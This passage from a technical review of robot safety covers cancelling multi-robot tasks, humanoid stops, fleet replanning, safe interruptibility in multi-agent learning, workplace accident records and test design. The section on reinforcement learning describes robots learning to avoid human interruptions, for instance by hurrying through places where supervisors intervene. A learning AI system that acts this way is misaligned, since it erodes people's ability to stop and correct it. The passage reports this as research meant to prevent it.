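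The rule works better for pausing a trip than for cancelling one. If an operator cancels the trip when A and B are at step 2 and they stay there, C will wait at the doorway forever, because the rule still reserves it for A and B. The controller has to move A and B to a parking place, remove the rest of their old route from the check, and plan again if they are in anyone's way. It must not remove the part of the route they are still using, or another robot could drive into them.

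### Slowing a joint task before abandoning it

When a person walks up to robots A and B while they are carrying the panel, keeping away from her conflicts with keeping hold of the panel. Lippi and Marino (2018), in *Safety in human-multi robot collaborative scenarios*, propose slowing the whole team along its planned path. They describe the joint task by the average position and orientation of the grippers and by the differences between the grippers. The average determines where the panel goes, and the differences set the distance between A and B.

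The method calculates a safety index from the person's distance to points along each arm and from how fast that distance is changing. When the index gets close to a set minimum, the controller slows the joint timetable:

σᵣ(t) = σₙ(s(t))

Here σₙ is the planned joint movement, σᵣ is the one the robots follow, and s(t) is how far through the plan they should be at time t. If s advances at half the normal rate, both robots move at half speed along the same path, so neither pulls on the panel. If A slowed down alone, it would pull on B.

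Slowing isn't always enough, since a person can walk into a robot that is standing still. If the controller can't keep the index above the minimum, it interrupts the task and lets the arms give way, somewhat like springs. It returns to the task once the person is safe again. Lippi and Marino tested the method in simulation and assumed that the robots know where the person is and follow their commanded movements accurately.

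The interruption is the most hazardous part for A and B. If they give way by different amounts, they can twist the panel or pull it out of a gripper, so they have to make any movement away from the person together while both are needed to hold the panel. Slowing first reduces how often they need to make that movement.

### Robots that cannot wait in place

Most of these methods require a robot to wait, which a walking humanoid can't always do. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it may have to step in place instead. If the link to its partner fails, a wheeled robot can brake and a drone can hover, but a humanoid has to keep balancing.

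If A and B were humanoids, A's extra step would push or pull on B through the panel, and B might then need a step of its own. The emergency stop would be worse, because both robots could fall over with the panel even if their grippers hold without power. Until someone solves this, two humanoids shouldn't carry a panel anywhere people could get close enough for the robots or the panel to fall on them.

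Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which two small humanoid NAO robots carried a stretcher. The leader sent its follower a series of planned commands, each with a time to carry it out, so that network delays wouldn't put them out of step. If the leader alone abandons the plan, the follower still has a list of steps and keeps walking. A joint cancel therefore also needs a set time, for example "both begin to lower at 12.4 seconds", far enough ahead for the follower to confirm it. If no confirmation arrives, the leader should keep to the old plan for as long as that is safe, because the follower is probably still carrying it out.

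A humanoid also takes up more room while waiting, because its arms, legs and torso move as it steps in place. Methods that treat the robot as a fixed disc can underestimate this space. The survey proposes that humanoids share a "motion envelope" covering the space the body is expected to occupy, the planned footsteps and how long the information stays valid. It also recommends repairing only the commitments that a failure affects, since a stumble may invalidate only part of a plan.

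There is some evidence that network trouble can make humanoids fall. In tests with up to 16 simulated humanoids on a real radio network, robots fell on rough ground when the network allocated capacity only on request, but almost none fell when it predicted their needs. However, none of the studies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed measured how network trouble changes the forces between robots holding the same object, which a designer of a joint cancel would need to know.

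### Cancelling tasks in a large fleet

An operator running dozens of robots can't plan how each one should withdraw from a task. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets one person add, cancel and reprioritise missions while a simulated fleet is working. Each mission consists of several tasks with rules about their order. When the operator cancels a mission, the planner discards the plans that depend on it and assigns the freed robots to other work, but it doesn't interrupt tasks already under way.

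In the main test, 80 robots completed 32 tasks in about three minutes. The operator cancelled one task 24 seconds in, and its team became available for other work at the next replanning. That team had formed nine seconds earlier, and the results don't show whether it had begun the task. In another simulation, with 12 drones, the operator cancelled a routine delivery that was obstructing a rescue. When two of the operator's requests conflicted, the system displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose between them.

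Replanning for the 80 robots took 0.36 seconds on average and 0.87 seconds at most. A robot moving at the simulation's top speed of 2.5 metres per second covers about 2.2 metres in 0.87 seconds. Wang and colleagues also tested fleets of up to 170 robots with failure probabilities of 5% and 10%, and the fleets still completed all their tasks by recruiting more robots. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how long a cancelled robot took to reach a safe state, and their main simulation used a simple motion model in which nothing could fall.

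Letting robots finish their current tasks avoids interrupting work midway, but its safety depends on where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose "carry the panel" and "drive the bolts" are separate tasks in HECTOR, and the operator cancels the mission while A and B are carrying the panel. They would finish carrying it, but the planner would have removed the bolting task. A and B would be left at the frame with a panel that neither can put down alone and no robot coming to bolt it in place. If the carry and the first two bolts were one task, the same rule would leave the panel safely attached. Designers who use this kind of rule should end a task only where every robot in it can let go.

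If the panel is about to hit someone, the operator needs a stop that interrupts the task.

### What other robots learn from an interruption

Cancelling a robot's part in a task can also affect later shifts if the robots learn from their work. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to favour the actions that earned more. If people often interrupt a robot in a certain situation, it may learn to avoid that situation, even if the interruptions had nothing to do with the quality of its work.

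El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that interrupting one robot in a team can distort what another robot learns, even if nobody has interrupted the second robot. Suppose robot A, working with robot B, is learning which of two aisles to use. It gets 10 points for each panel it delivers by the north aisle and 7 for each it delivers by the longer south aisle. Supervisors interrupt B on half of the trips through the north aisle, and A gets nothing for those trips. A's average for the north aisle falls to 5, so it learns to go south, treating the effect of the interruptions as a property of the aisle.

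They call a team's learning dynamically safely interruptible if it meets two conditions. Interruptions must not stop the robots from trying out all their actions, and what a robot learns from a given situation and set of actions must not depend on how often people interrupt. Whether a learning method can meet these conditions depends on what each robot observes:

- A **joint action learner** sees what its teammates do and keeps a separate score for each combination of actions. A would score "north aisle, B carrying" at 10 and "north aisle, B stopped" at 0, so more frequent interruptions would change neither score. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners can meet the conditions under realistic assumptions about the learning method.
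- An **independent learner** scores only its own actions, so it mixes trips on which B carried the panel with trips on which B stopped. The same assumptions are then not enough. The remedy is to detect interruptions and discard the affected experience, after which A's score for the north aisle returns to 10.

Discarding data can lose useful information, because frequent interruptions in the north aisle may mean that it is full of people. Robot A should then avoid the aisle because people are there, following a rule that someone has chosen, such as a ban at busy times. If the robots learn from lost reward instead, they may find other ways to avoid interruptions, such as hurrying through places where supervisors tend to intervene.

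The proofs concern learning rules, so they don't cover how a robot moves when someone interrupts it, and they don't apply to a robot whose model stays fixed while it works. They matter more for fleets that pool their experience. Nguyen and colleagues describe a factory in which one humanoid's correction for fitting a difficult clip becomes part of the whole fleet's policy. A false lesson from B's interruptions could spread the same way. The log of each trip should therefore record which robot was interrupted and when, so engineers can remove the affected data before training.

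## Accident records and tests

Accident records contain many cases of robots injuring or killing people by moving unexpectedly. They contain far fewer cases of people being confused about who was in control. However, most national records describe an accident in a few lines, which may not mention who gave the last command.

### Early studies

*Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) summarised the early research for NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute. One Swedish study found 15 accidents among 270 robots in two and a half years, or one per 45 robot-years. Industrial presses, until then the most hazardous machines in industry, had one per 50 machine-years. But with only 15 accidents, the true rate for robots could plausibly be from one per 27 robot-years to one per 80, so the study doesn't show that robots had accidents more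 often than presses. Pushing the wrong control was a common cause of the robot accidents.

In a later Swedish study of 36 accidents, 13 happened during programming, maintenance or start-up, and 14 happened while someone was adjusting the flow of material. Most of the machines were "manual manipulators" used to move material, so Helander and Karwan doubted how far the results applied to robots.

OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, concluded from Swedish and Japanese studies that many robot accidents happen during programming, adjustment, testing, cleaning and repair rather than normal operation. Later, larger collections of accident records mostly support this.

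### Deaths and injuries since 1992

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance. Of the 17 maintenance deaths whose descriptions give the type of work, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

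These are minimum figures. Layne believes his search missed some deaths, partly because it left out terms such as "manipulator". The count may also depend on how a robot is defined. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, NIOSH researchers had earlier counted 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, which is 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. The descriptions mention maintenance in 42% of deaths up to 2004 and 73% after that, but they also became more detailed, so the increase may not be real.

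Fencing may also be why a large share of the deaths occur during maintenance. As the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor points out, people are most likely to come near an enclosed robot when it isn't producing anything. Robots without fences could cause a different pattern of injuries, and records of mostly traditional robots are a poor guide to it.

The newest American figures come from Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. They identified 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved only medical treatment or at most a week off work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the injuries, and overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, caused 21%. In 202 claims the robot had no power, so an unexpected start can't explain them. In another 352, reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot had power.

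Claims fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. They had no reliable employee counts, so they couldn't calculate injury rates. The state insurer also doesn't cover most very large employers. They classify 76% of claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but their examples of collaborative applications include welding and material handling. The figure therefore doesn't show that arms designed for shared work cause three quarters of robot injuries.

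*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot-related accidents in severe injury reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots mainly caused fractures to the legs and feet. A sensor that detects a whole person may miss a hand or a foot, so the study recommends systems that can detect individual limbs and fingers.

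### Unexpected starts and confused control

*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) sorted 303 accident reports into seven types. Unexpected activation accounted for more than 60% of the accidents, and faulty commands formed a separate type. This is strong evidence that unexpected movement injures people. However, the percentage may be different for robot accidents in general, because the reports were not a random sample.

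An earlier study, *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents* (Guo, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), took 200 cases from previous research, 54 from OSHA and eight from a Google search, and kept only reports with enough detail to analyse. Researchers at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand worked on both studies, and the two sets of cases probably overlap.

Guo and colleagues found that people's misjudgements of whether a robot was active occurred together with nine different robot errors. This supports the concern about waiting robots that look switched off. Their list of types of human error also includes starting a robot without telling the people nearby.

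The best count of accidents involving confused control comes from a South Korean study, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021), which covers 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. About 43% happened during maintenance and 46% during operation, often while someone was doing an abnormal job such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly. The study attributes 13 accidents, or 3.5%, to "random operation by others", which it links to missing procedures and poor communication. Another 35 are classed as "maloperation", which includes both workers' mistakes and robot malfunctions, so the true share involving confused control could be higher.

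Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents, or 64%, to unsafe behaviour, but the ILO (2011), the United Nations labour agency, cites investigations in which human error caused less than 20% of accidents. Part of the gap may come from how investigators classify accidents. If a packer reaches into a waiting robot and the robot starts, one investigator may record an unsafe act and another may record a missing sensor.

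In the accidents Guo and colleagues studied, the most common combination of errors was that a worker had not properly locked out the power and the robot couldn't detect people and stop. Better training might have prevented some of these accidents, but a protective stop would have worked even when someone forgot the training.

### Investigated deaths and an untested allegation

In 1984, a die-casting operator entered the cell of a working robot, which trapped him between its back and a fixed steel pole. Investigators found that the cell's barrier was probably less effective at preventing deliberate entry than accidental entry, and that neither the operator nor his colleagues seemed to realise that the back of the robot could crush someone against the pole (CDC, 1985). *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes the pole as a safety bar and says the operator had 15 years'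 experience of die-casting but had received his week of robot training only three weeks before the accident.

These findings apply even when the robot works correctly. A person can know where the gripper is going and still not foresee where the back of the robot will swing. Most experiments on legible motion test only whether people can predict the gripper's goal, so they wouldn't reveal this danger.

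*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the 1984 death as the first publicly documented in the United States. Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts struck and killed a worker at a car plant. The robot kept running, and nobody found the worker for 30 minutes.

A more recent investigation, published in Washington State in 2018, concerned a laser-guided forklift. Layne reports that a worker was trying to remove debris from the forklift when it reactivated and crushed them. In another case Layne summarises, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck and killed a worker. In both cases, nobody had properly shut down the machine and locked out its power. Layne doesn't say whether the workers thought the machines were off.

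Claims in a lawsuit are weaker evidence unless a court or an investigator confirms them. The trade magazine ISHN describes a suit over a woman's death, which alleges that several safety mechanisms failed. It was unclear how the robot had entered her work area, and her colleagues found her only afterwards.

### Humanoid mishaps

In mid-2026, Mint republished a Wall Street Journal report that mentions two recent humanoid mishaps that went viral. One robot danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. The incidents show that humanoids can make unwanted contact with the public. The report gives no investigators' findings, so the cause could have been a fault, an operator's mistake or a spectator standing too close.

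Makers of humanoid robots told the Journal they knew of no case where one had seriously hurt or killed someone. They have an interest in saying so, and some humanoids still work behind barriers, such as Agility's at a car-parts factory. The statement also means little without knowing how many hours people have spent near the robots. Even after 100,000 hours without a serious injury, the true rate could still be three serious injuries per 100,000 hours, or about one every 17 years for someone who spends 2,000 hours a year beside a humanoid.

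Manufacturers can test a humanoid's emergency stop against general standards. But there is no safety standard yet for robots that must balance, so nobody can use one to certify that the stop is safe for someone standing next to the robot.

### Which tests exist

Clause 6 of ISO's final draft for robot installations covers checking that an installation meets its specification (verification) and suits its intended use (validation). It has separate headings for guards and protective devices, the settings of safety functions, and biomechanical limits, which restrict how hard a robot may press against or hit a person. No heading covers how well people can predict the robot or what happens when someone cancels a task.

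| Question | What to measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Can people tell where the robot is going? | Time until an observer names the right goal | Research measure |
| Do they guess wrongly? | Share of wrong predictions | Research measure |
| Does the robot stop soon enough? | Delay and distance from trigger to rest | Part of checking protective devices and their settings |
| Can a second station start it? | Any movement after a start command from another station | ISO has a clause on single point of control, but no separate heading for this test |
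| Is cancelling safe at every step? | Whether load, robots and people stay safe after each cancel | No heading in ISO's draft |

### Testing predictions

A test of predictability should have people stand where they will work and do their normal job while the robot moves. They press a button and name the robot's goal as soon as they feel sure of it. The useful result is the time left before the robot arrives. If a reach takes 2 seconds and a worker names the goal after 1.5, she has half a second left, which may be too little to pull her hand back.

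Researchers should count wrong predictions separately from "don't know" answers, because a worker who is unsure can keep clear, while one who is confidently wrong may put her hand in the robot's path. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of predictions are wrong, a test needs at least 59 independent predictions without an error. Asking one person 59 times wouldn't be enough, because that person may be unusually good at predicting the robot.

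People taking the test should also mark everywhere that any part of the robot will pass, since the back of the robot can be as dangerous as the gripper. Asking them whether they feel safe is a poor substitute. Helander and Karwan describe experiments by Nagamachi in which students judged whether they could pick up a part while a robot paused. The students rated pauses of three or four seconds as completely safe at every arm speed, although Nagamachi thought the robot should have been off. Helander and Karwan caution that robot operators in a real workplace might have judged differently.

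An IEEE project approved in November 2025 may make such studies easier to compare. The *Recommended Practice for Design of Human Subjects Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (P3108) will give guidance on selecting volunteers, reporting who they were and documenting the measures used. It is not yet a standard, and it covers how to design experiments, not how predictable a robot must be.

### Testing stops

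Stop tests should use the robot's highest speed, longest reach and heaviest load, and measure the whole stop, from the trigger until the robot is at rest. Technicians should repeat the tests during the robot's life because worn brakes stop it more slowly, which increases the separation distance people need.

When a person has to trigger the stop, their reaction time adds to the time the robot takes to stop. In a Japanese experiment that Helander and Karwan describe, 11 people pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to release the button. To include slower people, the researchers allowed 1.42 seconds, two standard deviations above the average. In that time, the arm would travel about 20 cm at 14 cm per second, and about 36 cm at 25 cm per second, the usual limit for manual work near a robot. Helander and Karwan call the 25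 cm per second limit "clearly arbitrary".

### Testing for a second source of control

To check single point of control, testers clear the danger zone, give control to one station and try to start the robot from each of the others. They should also try to start it through remote links and fleet software, since these can send commands without anyone touching a panel.

With four stations, there are 12 ways to pair the station in control with another from which testers try to start the robot. Testing each pair in three operating modes and five conditions (after an emergency stop, protective stop, pause, or power cut, and while waiting for a part) takes 180 attempts. The robot must stay still every time. Testers should then start it from the station in control and check that every stop device still works.

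Engineers should also send a start command from another station during a handover, when two stations might briefly both be active. Even 180 passed tests don't prove that a second station can never start the robot. A fault may appear only with unusual timing, so they also need to inspect the control logic and wiring.

### Cancelling at every step

Timing matters even more when robots share a task. In the panel example, a cancel was dangerous if it arrived in the 0.3 seconds after one robot checked its partner's grip and before the lift. If the whole task took 60 seconds, a cancel at a random moment would have a 1 in 200 chance of falling in that gap, and a test with 15 random cancels would have only about a 7% chance of finding the fault.

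A simulator can instead cancel one robot's part per run, covering every robot at every tenth of a second. For three robots, that takes 1,800 runs. A run passes only if the load always has enough support, no robot starts a step that depends on unfinished work, and every robot reaches a safe state within a set time. Some runs should also delay or lose the cancel message, to test what a robot does when it receives late notice, or none, that its partner has withdrawn.

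Engineers should then repeat the riskiest cases on the real robots with a dummy load and nobody nearby. A simulator may not reproduce a slipping gripper, a worn brake or a bending panel, and any of these could make a cancellation unsafe even when the software responds correctly.
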